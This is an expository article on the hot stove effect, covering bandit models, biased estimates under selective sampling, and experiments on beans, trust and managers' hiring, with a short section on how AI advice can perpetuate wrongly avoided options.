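# The Hot Stove Effect and AI Advice: Why Wrongly Avoided Options Escape Correction

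## What the hot stove effect is and what it requires

The hot stove effect is the tendency of learners who avoid what has gone badly to keep their underestimates and correct their overestimates. It can arise wherever people, firms or machines learn what things are worth by trying them. Suppose a diner visits a good restaurant on the one night when half the kitchen is off sick. The meal is bad, so she never goes back and never finds out that she misjudged the place. Suppose she also visits a poor restaurant that happens to serve her one excellent meal. She returns, and after three or four dinners she knows what the cooking there is usually like. Her two first impressions were equally far from the truth, but she corrected only the overestimate.

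Her policy was still sensible. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a survey chapter that starts from the same habit of returning to restaurants one likes, describes the habit as usually adaptive and adds that even a rational algorithm can be subject to the bias. The diner may reason flawlessly about every meal she eats and still misjudge a restaurant she avoids, because she doesn't eat there.

### Where the idea comes from

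Individuals and institutions are often said to avoid risk and resist change. The usual explanation is a trait, such as a dislike of uncertainty or a culture unwilling to try anything new. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell, then at the Stockholm School of Economics, and James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, showed that a learner with none of these traits can end up behaving as if it had them, simply by repeating what has worked.

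Suppose many investors choose between two funds with the same average return, one steady and one volatile. The steady fund disappoints nobody on the first try. The volatile one disappoints about half of those who try it, and they leave and never revise their low opinion of it. The others stay until a run of bad results drives some of them out too. After a while, most of the investors hold the steady fund and appear risk-averse, though none of them minds risk. Something similar happens to new methods that take practice, because their worst results come first. Denrell and March extended the argument from learning to competitive selection. If firms copy whatever has recently done well, none will copy a good practice that had an unlucky start.

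People may still dislike risk itself. Their choices alone can't show whether they do, because a real dislike of risk and a history of unlucky first tries lead to the same avoidance. One way to separate the two is to show people the outcome of the option they rejected. Their caution should then fade if it came from missing information, but persist if they dislike risk.

The hot stove effect is named after an example in Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897). Twain warned against taking more from an experience than the wisdom that is in it, and described a cat that sits down on a hot stove-lid. She will never do that again, which is well, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one anymore". The cat was right that the lid was hot, but because she stayed away, she had no chance to notice that it had cooled.

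### Four cases, two of them invisible

A decision about a single option can come out in four ways. In the table, "good" and "bad" refer to the option's average yield over many tries.

| The option is | The learner | Result | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | takes it | correct acceptance | its outcomes, mostly good |
| good | rejects it | avoidance error | nothing |
| bad | takes it | approach error | its outcomes, mostly bad |
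| bad | rejects it | correct rejection | nothing |

An avoidance error is rejecting an option that would have turned out well. Statisticians would call this a false negative, where "positive" means "worth trying". An approach error, or false positive, is taking an option that turns out badly. A rejected option's forgone outcome is what it would have yielded. Feedback is one-sided when the learner receives it only for the options she takes.

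Under one-sided feedback, people can't tell their avoidance errors from their correct rejections. The diner made an avoidance error when she decided not to return to the restaurant, and she repeats it each time she chooses a worse one instead. Going there on the bad evening was not an error, because the restaurant was a good option and she had bad luck.

The two invisible cases can also distort how learners judge their own record. An employer who looks back over ten years of hiring can count the recruits who failed but not the rejected applicants who would have done well. If she then tries to make fewer mistakes, she can track only her approach errors, so she raises her hiring standard. Her record improves, but she makes more avoidance errors.

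### The three conditions

The effect requires three conditions at the same time. Early results are noisy, so a good option can look bad at first. The learner's beliefs determine what she tries, and she gets feedback only on what she tries.

Without noise, every meal would match the kitchen's average, so the diner would know that average after one visit and would not underestimate it. The more the meals vary, the further off her first impression can be. For a simple two-period case, Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, derived that the bias grows with the variability of the payoffs.

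A diner who ate at every restaurant in town on a fixed rota would return to a good one even if she disliked her first meal there, so she could correct her mistaken opinion. Denrell's main result is that the bias persists even when a low opinion makes the learner sample an option less often rather than avoid it entirely. For example, a firm may prefer graduates of one university but hire a few from a second when too few from the first accept its offers. The firm keeps learning about the second university, but slowly, so later hires do less to correct the impression left by an unlucky first batch than they would have done after a lucky one. With enough hires the bias disappears, but that can take a long time. Anything that weakens the effect of opinions on sampling helps. Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and poorer recall all make learners more willing to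 try risky and new things, but also make them stick longer with options that really are bad.

If a friend ate at the abandoned restaurant every week and reported honestly, the diner would learn that she had misjudged it without going back. Laboratory experimenters can provide the same kind of information by showing participants the forgone outcome after each choice. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, treats this complete feedback as a way of controlling the effect.

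Wrong generalisation can produce the hot stove effect even without noise. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) studies this in a world with no randomness. Suppose the only bad restaurants in a town are the seafood restaurants on the harbour. A diner who has had two bad dinners there may decide that seafood is the problem and avoid all of it, including an excellent fish restaurant inland that she has never tried. As long as she avoids that restaurant, she won't find out that it is good.

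Rich and Gureckis first tested the idea on simulated learners that chose whether to approach or avoid 16 kinds of prospect. Approaching any of the four kinds that combined two particular features lost 5 points, and approaching any other kind earned 1. Learners that saw payoffs only for what they approached went on avoiding some of the good kinds, while learners that saw every payoff soon reached the maximum of 12 points per block of 16 trials. Another group received as much feedback as the learners that kept avoiding good kinds, but on randomly picked trials instead of the ones they chose to approach, and it developed no bias. This suggests that the bias arises because learners' own beliefs determine which payoffs they miss, not merely because they get less feedback.

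### Greedy choice and exploration

Mathematicians and computer scientists study this situation as the bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the chosen option's payoff. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A monograph, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), gives the example of a doctor who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how that patient would have responded to another. The options are available from the start, and the difficulty is judging them. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper in *Organization Science*, calls this a problem of evaluation, as distinct from a problem of discovery, where the difficulty is finding a good option among a great many.

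A learner who follows the greedy rule always chooses the option that currently looks best. Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, not just for its expected reward. The monograph gives a small example of what can happen without exploration. Option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average, with an expected reward of 3/4. The learner tries each option once and then follows the greedy rule.

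One time in four, B pays 0 on its first try. The learner now rates B at 0 and A at 1/2, so she chooses A, receives exactly what she expected, and goes on choosing A for ever, at an average loss of 1/4 per round. Over 100 rounds that comes to about 25 points. (A good first try does not make her safe, since a run of zeros soon afterwards can have the same result. If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, her total chance of ending up stuck on A is one in three.)

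If B instead pays 1 with probability only 1/4, it is the worse option, again by 1/4 of a point on average. The first try still misleads her one time in four, now by paying 1. She then rates B at 1 and keeps choosing it, but the zeros she gets pull her estimate down. On average, she drops B for good after four more tries and loses one point in total. Her initial misjudgement was 3/4 of a point in both versions, but when B was the better option, avoiding it lost her an average of 1/4 of a point in every remaining round.

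Learners can get stuck like this in ordinary problems as well as contrived ones. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) modelled a stream of people who each make a few choices between two options after seeing the results of everyone before them. One of their motivating cases is people who try out ways of using an AI system and share what they find. Each person has some reason to explore, because a discovery on the first try helps with the second. But for any fixed number of choices per person, there is some chance in every version of the problem that the group gives up on the better option after a handful of tries. Always choosing the option that looks best does succeed in some other settings. For instance, if the cases a learner meets differ enough from one another, the option that looks best keeps changing, and she ends up trying everything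 without meaning to.

Exploration also means spending rounds on options that look worse and mostly are worse. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) argue that over a limited number of rounds it can be better to tolerate an occasional permanent mistake than to do the exploration that would rule it out. They kept the greedy rule but credited every option with some imaginary early successes, so that the learner needs more bad results before dropping one. In their simulations, well-tuned versions matched or beat the leading exploring algorithms. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the learner has to use what she finds, a point March drew from the bandit literature in *Interview with James G. March* (2002). He thought most organisations do not look very far ahead and so often explore too little.

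### An adviser in place of a bad meal

An adviser, here meaning an AI system whose recommendations influence which options people try, can produce the same lasting avoidance without the bad meal. Suppose the diner asks one where to eat, and it rates the good restaurant low, perhaps because the few reviews in its data came from the night the cooks were ill, or because it groups the restaurant with worse ones nearby. The low rating keeps her away, as her own disappointment did before, and she gets feedback only on the restaurant she tries instead. If the adviser had wrongly sent her to a poor restaurant, she would have discovered the mistake by eating there.

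An adviser that never updates keeps its low rating of the restaurant until somebody corrects it. Updating on its users' results may not help much, because that feedback is one-sided. The users it steers away from the restaurant send back no results about it. Some diners will ignore the advice or hear about the place from a neighbour, and their dinners can supply the missing evidence if word gets back to the adviser or its other users. Experiments could measure how often that happens, but few have yet followed people taking AI advice over a long run of choices, so the case that AI advice preserves such errors rests mainly on the theory.

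## Why selective sampling makes estimates too low

Denrell used a two-period model to show that the hot stove effect does not require complete avoidance. The learner in the model makes no reasoning errors and uses nothing more complicated than an average.

### A small sample after a bad start

Suppose many firms each want to know how good a certain university's graduates are. They score the performance of every graduate they hire, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each firm first hires two graduates. If their average score is above 0, the firm hires ten more. If it is below 0, the firm hires only one more. Each firm then averages all its scores, counting every hire equally.

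A firm whose first two hires average +1 starts with a total score of 2. Its ten later hires will add 0 on average, so its expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. A firm whose first two hires average −1 makes only one more hire, who also adds 0 on average, so its expected final average is −2/3. The two starts were equally likely and equally far from the true average of 0, but the unlucky firm's expected final average is four times as far from it as the lucky firm's.

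Most starts are less extreme than that. The mean first average is +0.56 for firms that start above zero and −0.56 for firms that start below it. Later hires lower the first group's mean to +0.09 but raise the second group's only to −0.38. Over all firms, the mean final estimate is −0.141, although the true value is 0 and every firm calculated correctly.

Denrell's formula for the mean estimate is equivalent to

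$$\text{mean estimate} = -\sigma\sqrt{k}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of first observations, *h* and *l* are the sizes of the large and the small second sample, σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and *c* is the cut-off that the first average must exceed to earn the large sample. The symbol φ stands for the height of the standard normal curve, which is 0.399 at its peak. The last bracket is the difference between the weight that a single first observation carries after a bad start and after a good one. With *k* = 2, *h* = 10, *l* = 1, σ = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula gives −1.414 × 0.399 × (1/3 − 1/12) = −0.141. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean estimate is −0.705.

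The cut-off determines how much luck affects the size of the second sample. If the firms required a first average of +1 before hiring ten more, the mean estimate would be only −0.052. Few firms would reach that mark, so nearly all of them would hire only one more graduate, regardless of how their first two had done.

Denrell also reports that 58.7% of the firms end with a negative average (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). About 37% of the firms that started above zero end below it, because ten further hires can easily outweigh the first two. Only about 20% of the firms that started below zero end above it, because one further hire seldom outweighs the first two.

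In the next table, the number of further hires after a bad start varies, while the number after a good start stays at ten. The values follow from Denrell's model.

| Further hires after a bad start | Expected final average if the first two averaged −1 | Mean estimate over all firms | Firms that end below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.235 | 68.3% |
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.141 | 58.5% |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.094 | 55.8% |
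| 5 | −0.29 | −0.034 | 52.3% |
| 10 | −0.17 | 0 | 50.0% |

The top row shows complete avoidance, which earlier models of the hot stove effect assumed. Hiring one more graduate removes 40% of the bias, but some remains until the firms hire as many graduates after a bad start as after a good one.

The firms could also remove the bias by hiring only one more graduate after a good start. Their overestimates would then last as long as their underestimates, and the two would cancel out on average. This would not be an improvement, because the lucky firms would know less than before. The bias arises because firms correct overestimates better than underestimates, so its size alone is a poor measure of how much they have learned.

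### The general result and its reverse

Denrell proved that the mean estimate is too low for any payoff distribution and any sampling rule under which the second sample gets larger as the first average gets higher. If the first average comes from *k* observations and the second sample adds *n* more, the first average makes up *k*/(*k* + *n*) of the final average. A higher first average leads to a larger second sample and so gets less weight. The bias equals the covariance between the first average and its weight, which is therefore negative. If the payoffs are also symmetric around a single peak, more than half of the learners end up with an estimate below the true value.

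Learners who give recent results more weight than old ones have the same problem. Suppose a learner moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards each new payoff. After one more payoff, 80% of her early error remains, but after ten more, about 11% does. If she tries the option once more after a bad start but ten more times after a good one, she corrects most of her early optimism but little of her early pessimism.

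The direction of the bias depends on the sampling rule. A learner who samples more when early results look bad will overestimate on average. Suppose a factory inspector tests two parts from each batch, then orders ten more tests if they look bad but only one if they look good. She soon clears a good batch that had an unlucky start, but a poor batch that had a lucky start often keeps its good rating. With the numbers from the hiring example, her mean estimate would be +0.141.

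Most learners choose more than twice, and among several options. For those cases, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) proved in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the bias in an option's average equals minus the covariance between that average and the number of times the learner tried the option, divided by the mean number of tries. If options with better records get more tries, the covariance is positive and the estimates are too low.

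The hiring example shows where the missing value went. Half of the firms end up with twelve hires who average +0.094, and half with three hires who average −0.376. Twelve times 0.094 is 1.13, and so is three times 0.376, so the scores of all the hires together still add up to zero on average. An observer who pooled every hire from every firm would get the right answer. The underestimate appears only when each firm's opinion counts equally, because the pessimistic firms have fewer hires behind their opinions. (Pooling is less help if the firms see one another's results while they are still deciding whom to hire.)

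Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the averages are too low for a broad class of rules, including the greedy rule and several standard bandit algorithms. Their proof assumes that improving an option's record never makes the rule less likely to choose it, and that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks.

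The paper's smallest example has three rounds. Two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner tries both once, then gives the third try to whichever did better, or to option A if they tied. Option A misses a second try only when it paid 0 and option B paid 1, so her estimate of A goes uncorrected only when it is too low. Her mean estimate of A is 0.4375, below the true value of 0.5. By a similar argument, her mean estimate of B is also 0.4375.

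That result concerns an option picked in advance and judged at a time fixed in advance, so learners can still overestimate their favourites. Suppose two options are both worth 0, and a learner tries each once, with a standard deviation of 1 in the results. The one that looks better will average about +0.56 because she picked it for looking better. Deciding when to stop can also raise estimates. If she tries something that works half the time and stops at her first success, the success rate she has seen will average 69%. Shin and colleagues proved that choosing or stopping on good results pushes estimates up when the sampling itself ignores the results. When sampling, stopping and choosing all depend on the results, the net bias can go either way. A learner can therefore overestimate the option she has just chosen while underestimating the ones she left behind.

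### Learners who allow for small samples

The firms in the hiring example naively treated an average of three scores as equally reliable as an average of twelve, though the average of three deserves less trust. A Bayesian learner accounts for this difference. She starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible true value is before she has any evidence, and updates it by the rules of probability. With only a few observations, her estimate stays closer to the prior.

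Denrell proved that Bayesian learners are right on average across the prior. If the true values of the options they meet average 0, their final beliefs also average 0, no matter how early results affected their sample sizes. This is because a learner who could predict that her next sample would, on average, raise her estimate should have raised it already. Taking a larger or smaller sample therefore can't shift her belief in a predictable direction.

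Even so, when both the prior and the payoffs are normal, most of these learners end up below the prior mean if better first impressions lead to larger samples. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and single payoffs scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the learner takes two observations, then ten more if her belief is positive and one more if it is negative. In the end, 53.4% of learners believe that their option is worth less than 0, although only half of the options are. With noisier payoffs, the share is 57.7%. (Denrell labels this case a variance of 5, but the figure fits a standard deviation of 5.)

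Most learners end up with a negative belief even though the mean belief is not negative, because larger samples move beliefs further. Of the learners whose first belief is positive, nearly 18% change to a negative one, since ten more observations can overturn a first impression. Of those whose first belief is negative, only about 11% change to a positive one, so more learners become negative than become positive. The positive beliefs that survive rest on a dozen observations and can be quite extreme, while the negative ones rest on three and stay closer to zero. The smaller group's stronger positive beliefs therefore offset the larger group's weaker negative ones in the mean.

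Even if one of these learners knows that half of all options are worth more than 0 and that most learners in her position end up with estimates below 0, she has no reason to change her own estimate. It already accounts for everything she observed, so raising it would make it less accurate on average. To change the pattern, she would have to collect different evidence.

A learner whose beliefs are right on average across the prior can still be wrong about every good option. Denrell gives the example of an option whose true value is 5, when the prior mean is 0 and both the prior and the noise have a variance of 1. After one observation, the learner's belief averages only 2.5, because the prior pulls it down. For options worth −5, it would average −2.5, and across all options the errors cancel. Good options are underestimated even with fixed samples, because evidence takes time to outweigh the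 prior, but this becomes a problem if the learner gives up on a good option before that happens.

### The fox and the badgers

Even a learner who takes every future payoff into account can permanently give up on a good option. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, modelled this with a fox that comes across one burrow after another. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth −1. In a good environment, a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, so digging earns 0.5 on average. In a bad one, three quarters do, so digging loses 0.5 on average. The fox knows that the two environments are equally likely, but not which one it lives in. It gets no payoff or information from walking past a burrow. At each step, it has a 5% chance of dying from an unrelated cause.

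Meacham and Bergstrom computed the rule that gives the fox the highest expected lifetime payoff. With these numbers, the fox should dig until badgers outnumber rabbits by two, then never dig again. A fox that finds a badger in its first burrow should put the chance of a bad environment at 75%. It will then lose 0.25 on average from the next dig, but it should dig anyway, because finding out that the environment is good would let it gain from many later burrows. Once badgers are two ahead, the chance of a bad environment is 90%, and the information is no longer worth the expected loss.

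After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the surviving foxes in good environments wrongly believe they live in a bad one. In bad environments, only 0.2% make the opposite mistake. Most of the wrongly pessimistic foxes dug up a few burrows, had bad luck and stopped. A wrongly optimistic fox keeps digging and soon finds enough badgers to correct its belief. The 11.1% is one in nine, the same as the chance that badgers will ever get two ahead in a good environment.

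If foxes waited until badgers were three ahead, only one in 27 would make the mistake of giving up on a good environment. But foxes in bad environments would also wait longer, and they would meet more badgers. The next table compares several stopping rules, with payoffs calculated from the model's parameters.

| The fox quits when badgers lead by | Foxes in good environments that ever quit | Lifetime payoff, good environment | Lifetime payoff, bad environment | Average |
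|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 9.92 | −3.19 | 3.36 |
| never quits | 0% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |

Waiting for a lead of three instead of two gains 0.64 in a good environment and loses 0.75 in a bad one. Since the fox can't tell which it is in, it does better to quit at a lead of two and accept a one-in-nine chance of missing out on rabbits for life. Meacham and Bergstrom conclude that any more optimistic rule would lower the expected payoff, and that natural selection would favour the rule that produces these mistakes.

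The foxes that quit also judge their evidence correctly. Each fox that ever sees badgers get two ahead assigns a 90% probability to living in a bad environment, and nine in ten of these foxes do live in one. The tenth draws the same sound conclusion from the same kind of evidence, but it is wrong. A lasting avoidance error therefore doesn't prove that the learner reasoned badly or followed a bad policy.

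How many such errors are worth accepting depends on the circumstances. A fox with only a 1% chance of dying at each step has more time to use what it learns, so by the same calculation it should wait until badgers are four ahead before giving up. It would then give up on a good environment only about once in 81 times. If badgers were more harmful, it should give up sooner. The calculation also assumes that the fox's prior is accurate, that the environment stays the same and that only the fox's own payoff counts. If other foxes could learn from watching it dig, another try might be worth more to the group than to the fox.

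The asymmetry is robust. Meacham and Bergstrom varied how common badgers are in each environment, and in over 93% of the combinations, more foxes were wrong in good environments than in bad ones. When they instead varied the death rate and how much harm a badger does, this held in every case.

They also built a version in which the fox can listen at the burrow before deciding. Badgers are usually louder than rabbits. The difference is small in a bad environment but large in a good one, where a fox can dig safely unless it hears a lot of noise. Even a fox that walks away slowly learns from the sounds which environment it is in, so it can't get stuck forever. But after 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments were still wrong, compared with 4.5% in bad ones. A fox that meets a badger after hearing only moderate noise stops digging at burrows that sound like that, so it misses the direct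 evidence that most of them are safe.

Meacham and Bergstrom propose that a similar process contributes to anxiety disorders in people. They note that this would help explain why exposure therapy works, since the therapist has patients face the things they fear, which gives them the evidence they had been avoiding. The model's percentages depend on the chosen parameters and do not estimate how many people are too anxious.

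### What more sampling corrects

A firm that keeps hiring even one graduate a year from the university will eventually judge it correctly, because a few unlucky hires become a smaller share of the evidence. Two unlucky hires are two thirds of the evidence after three hires but only 2% after a hundred.

Nie and colleagues compared the greedy rule with an algorithm that keeps exploring by giving extra credit to options with few tries. In 1,000 simulated runs of 500 rounds each, the learner chose among three options worth 2, 1.5 and 1 on average. Under the exploring algorithm, the underestimate of the best option soon shrank towards zero. Under the greedy rule, it shrank for a while and then levelled off, because in some runs the best option had an undeservedly poor record and the learner had settled on a worse one. The two inferior options could stay underestimated under either rule, though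 less severely under the exploring one.

The bias can fade slowly even when a learner keeps exploring. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated the bias under UCB1, a standard algorithm that never permanently drops an option. For options tied for best, their formula implies that going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces the ratio of the bias to the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average) by only about 30%. The bias itself shrinks much faster because the standard error also shrinks, so it does little harm to a learner who just wants to pick a good option. It matters more to someone who later uses the data for a statistical test. An inferior option gets far fewer tries, and the same increase in rounds only about halves its bias. Algorithms that explore more have less bias, but they earn less reward while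 they run.

If sampling stops, the estimate stays where it was. A fox that quits after two badgers still puts the chance of a bad environment at 90% when it passes its hundredth burrow. This can happen even under an optimal policy. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes Michael Rothschild's 1974 result that a seller who experiments optimally with a limited set of prices may never learn the true demand. Andrew McLennan found in 1984 that this can also happen when the seller can set any price.

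Harrison and colleagues describe how a seller can stop learning even though she keeps making offers and seeing the results. She knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the chance of a sale at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p* on the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3*p* on the second. At a price of 1, the chance is 50% on both, so sales at that price don't help her identify the correct curve. If she always sets the price that looks best for the next customer, she can drift towards 1 and stay there, although the best price is 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second. She then doesn't see what would have happened at other prices, which could have helped her identify the correct curve.

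The results of Rothschild and McLennan depend on discounting, which means counting later payoffs for less than earlier ones. The fox's risk of death has the same effect, since the fox may not live to use what it learns. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that researchers often overlook this condition. It cites a 1981 proof by F. P. Kelly that learning becomes complete under the corresponding rule without discounting. When payoffs continue forever and later ones count in full, even a small chance of having misjudged which option is better eventually justifies another try. Foxes and firms have limited time, so it can be rational for them to stop trying an option even though they may have misjudged it.

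## How strongly the effect shows in people, and when it does not

The firms and foxes in the models follow fixed rules. People also get curious, hear from friends and arrive with opinions they formed elsewhere, and any of these influences could weaken or hide the hot stove effect. Experimenters can isolate the effect by varying only whether people see the outcomes of the options they reject.

### Learning which beans to eat

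In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students played a computer game set on a planet where the only food was beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one removed 10, and every turn used 1. The players encountered each of 36 beans three times. Half of the beans were good, and players learned what a bean did only if they ate it. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

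The students recognised 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones, when guessing would have given them 50%. They had trouble telling similar beans apart, and a student who mistook a good bean for a bad one stopped eating it and so never discovered the mistake. Bad luck with good beans can't explain the gap, because a bean's value never changed during the game.

Fazio and colleagues ran the game again with 208 students and showed half of them what each rejected bean would have done. These students learned the good beans as well as the bad ones, while the others again did worse on the good ones. If the gap arose because bad experiences are easier to remember, both groups should have shown it. In another version, good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2 for one group, while for the other group good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. The first group took more of the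 beans (73% against 63%) and showed a smaller gap.

Some of the players' pessimism had a different source, which seems to be a general wariness that people bring to anything resembling a known bad thing. Even players who had seen every outcome during the game tended to call new beans bad when these lay halfway between known good ones and known bad ones. Fazio and colleagues compared this with a simple neural network that learned from the same beans. When the network got feedback only on the beans it "ate", it recognised nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones, much as people did. Once the researchers allowed for that gap, the network had no further tendency to call new beans bad.

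### False warnings and false recommendations

Fazio and colleagues also tested what happens when the first impression comes from someone else. Before the game, 75 students read notes, supposedly from two earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes recommended these beans and others warned against them, and each kind of advice was true for some students and false for others.

Students who had read a note falsely recommending the beans ate them and lost energy. By the fourth encounter, these students avoided the beans as often as those who had read a true warning. Students who had read a false warning were still avoiding the beans after 15 encounters, and they were much worse than any other group at classifying them. The notes came from supposed fellow players, but a wrong warning from an AI adviser could also last, because people who avoid an option don't see its results.

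The warning produced the effect only when it changed what people did. In an earlier version with a milder tip from only one player, the advice had no overall effect, and the asymmetry appeared only among the roughly half of participants who acted on the tip at first. Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007), in *Attitude learning through exploration*, found something similar when they told 90 students either that most beans were bad and it was best not to eat when in doubt, or the reverse. The tip made little difference on average, but students who closely followed the advice to eat few beans ended up with a large gap between their knowledge of bad beans and of good ones, while those who closely followed the advice to eat lots had no such gap. The students chose how closely to follow the tip, so their own caution may account for part of the difference.

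The students also rated how effective their strategy had been. Their ratings fell sharply with the share of bad beans they had eaten (a correlation of −0.60) but were almost unrelated to the share of good beans (−0.04). A player could therefore pass up most of the good beans and still think she had played well.

### Why the simplest version is hard to produce

After their simulations, Rich and Gureckis ran an experiment in which 101 people chose whether to collect honey from 16 varieties of bee. A friendly variety paid 2 cents and a dangerous one cost 10. As in the simulations, only the four varieties that combined two particular features were dangerous. After 64 visits, people who had seen every outcome made the right choice on 81.5% of test trials, compared with 71.5% for people who had seen outcomes only when they tried to collect honey. The second group more often relied on a single feature,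 for instance by avoiding all spotted bees, and so missed some friendly ones. Yet this group did not earn significantly less in the test, partly because a few people in the other group approached nearly every variety, including the dangerous ones.

Both this game and the bean game involve confusion between similar things. Rich and Gureckis describe the textbook case, in which someone has bad luck with a single variable option and gives it up, as surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. Their data suggest that this is partly because people see value in exploring. In the first 16 trials, people who could learn about a hive only by approaching it did so more often than people who got the information without approaching. The experiment made exploring easy, since a sting cost 10 cents and the screen showed how many trials remained. A manager choosing whom to hire has more to lose from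 a bad hire and less idea of how many more chances she will get.

### Trusting strangers

Most people have dealt with strangers for years before they enter a laboratory. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) asked whether people stay too suspicious because they find out when someone they trusted betrays them, but not when someone they distrusted would have honoured their trust. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money.

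In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean reports that each of the 120 participants saw 56 strangers and had €7.50 to keep or hand over. Handing it over could turn it into €30, and a trustworthy stranger would give back half. The participants thought that 52% of the strangers would do so, but 80% would. If untrustworthy strangers kept everything, handing over the money returned €12 on average. At the participants' estimate, it would return only €7.80, hardly more than they already had, so their pessimism was large enough to make refusing look reasonable. The pessimism remained when Fetchenhauer and Dunning paid people for accurate estimates, so it was not just careless guessing.

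Some participants learned what every stranger would have done, some learned this only about the strangers they trusted, and some learned nothing. Among participants who learned about every stranger, the average estimate rose to 71%, closing about two thirds of the gap. They handed over the money 70% of the time and became more trusting as the session went on. Participants in the other two groups remained more cynical.

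The experiment shows that feedback on every stranger reduces cynicism, but it doesn't show that one-sided feedback caused the cynicism, because participants were already too cynical when they arrived. In *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues discuss another explanation, that people underestimate others to protect themselves against costly mistakes. Both explanations could be true. Fear of being cheated may lead people to start with a low estimate, and a lack of feedback may keep them from raising it.

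### Outcomes that people fill in for themselves

Oddly, feedback on the people they trusted did not help participants more. If four in five strangers were trustworthy, most of those a participant trusted would have repaid her. From those results alone, she should have concluded that about 80% of strangers were trustworthy, or more if she could pick them well.

Rich and Gureckis cite experiments by Maria Henriksson, Ebba Elwin and Peter Juslin (2010), which suggest that people who get no feedback may store the outcome they expected as if it had happened. Psychologists call this constructivist coding. A person who does this after rejecting an option she expected to be bad will remember the rejection as correct.

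This could explain the puzzle in the trust experiment. Suppose a participant trusts half of the strangers, and 80% of those she trusts repay her. She can still believe that only 52% of all strangers are trustworthy if she assumes that 24% of those she turned away would have repaid her. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's result is what we would expect if people reasoned this way, but it doesn't show that they did.

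Filling in unseen outcomes can also distort a person's view of her own judgement. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 applicants. Of the 40 she hires, 30 do well, and of the 60 she rejects, 20 would have done well. Her conclusions about her judgement depend on how she treats the 60 outcomes she can't see.

| Treatment of the rejected applicants | Share of applicants she thinks would do well | Share of her decisions she thinks were right |
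|---|---|---|
| She leaves them out | 75% | 75% |
| She records every rejection as correct | 30% | 90% |
| She finds out how they would have done | 50% | 70% |

An employer who leaves out the applicants she rejected overrates the whole pool, because the ones she hired were better than average. If she instead records every rejection as correct, she underrates the pool and greatly overrates her own judgment.

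Filling in outcomes can also make a mistaken rejection harder to reverse. In the standard account of the hot stove effect, the diner's low opinion of the restaurant does not change after her one bad meal. But if she stays away nine times and adds an imagined bad meal to her memory each time, she ends up with ten. One good dinner would then make her remembered record one good meal in eleven, when her real record is one in two. Rich and Gureckis expect that filling in outcomes this way would strengthen their simulated learners' bias.

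### Managers who had a bad start

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, studied 7,615 new department managers at a large US retailer between 2009 and 2016. Each manager picked from a shortlist drawn from a common pool of applicants. Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or the manager dismissed them within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed for at least a year.

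Black and white workers had similar records at the firm. In a typical round of hiring, 21% of the Black hires and 19% of the white hires quit or lost their jobs within three months, so a manager whose first Black hire left early had mostly been unlucky. Even so, the Black share of these managers' hires fell by about 14% over the next three rounds and by about 5% over the three after that, a period of 12 to 15 months. After a dozen rounds, or about two and a half years, managers with a bad first experience were still 5 percentage points less likely than the rest to have hired another Black worker.

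Good first experiences had no lasting effect, and bad first experiences with white workers had little. One likely reason is that about two thirds of the hires were white. A manager could hardly stop hiring white workers after one bad experience, so she kept learning about them, but she could avoid Black workers and still fill her vacancies. The effect was also larger in areas with fewer Black residents, where avoiding Black workers is easier. (Benson and Lepage add that managers may know less about a minority group to begin with and so react more strongly to each experience with it.)

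Two findings suggest that the correlation comes from learning, and not from prejudiced managers who hire fewer Black workers and also drive away the ones they hire. After a bad experience, a manager's later Black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that she had started to demand more of Black applicants. If prejudiced managers were driving workers away, they should have kept having bad experiences. Managers with more hiring experience also reacted less, as one would expect if they were learning.

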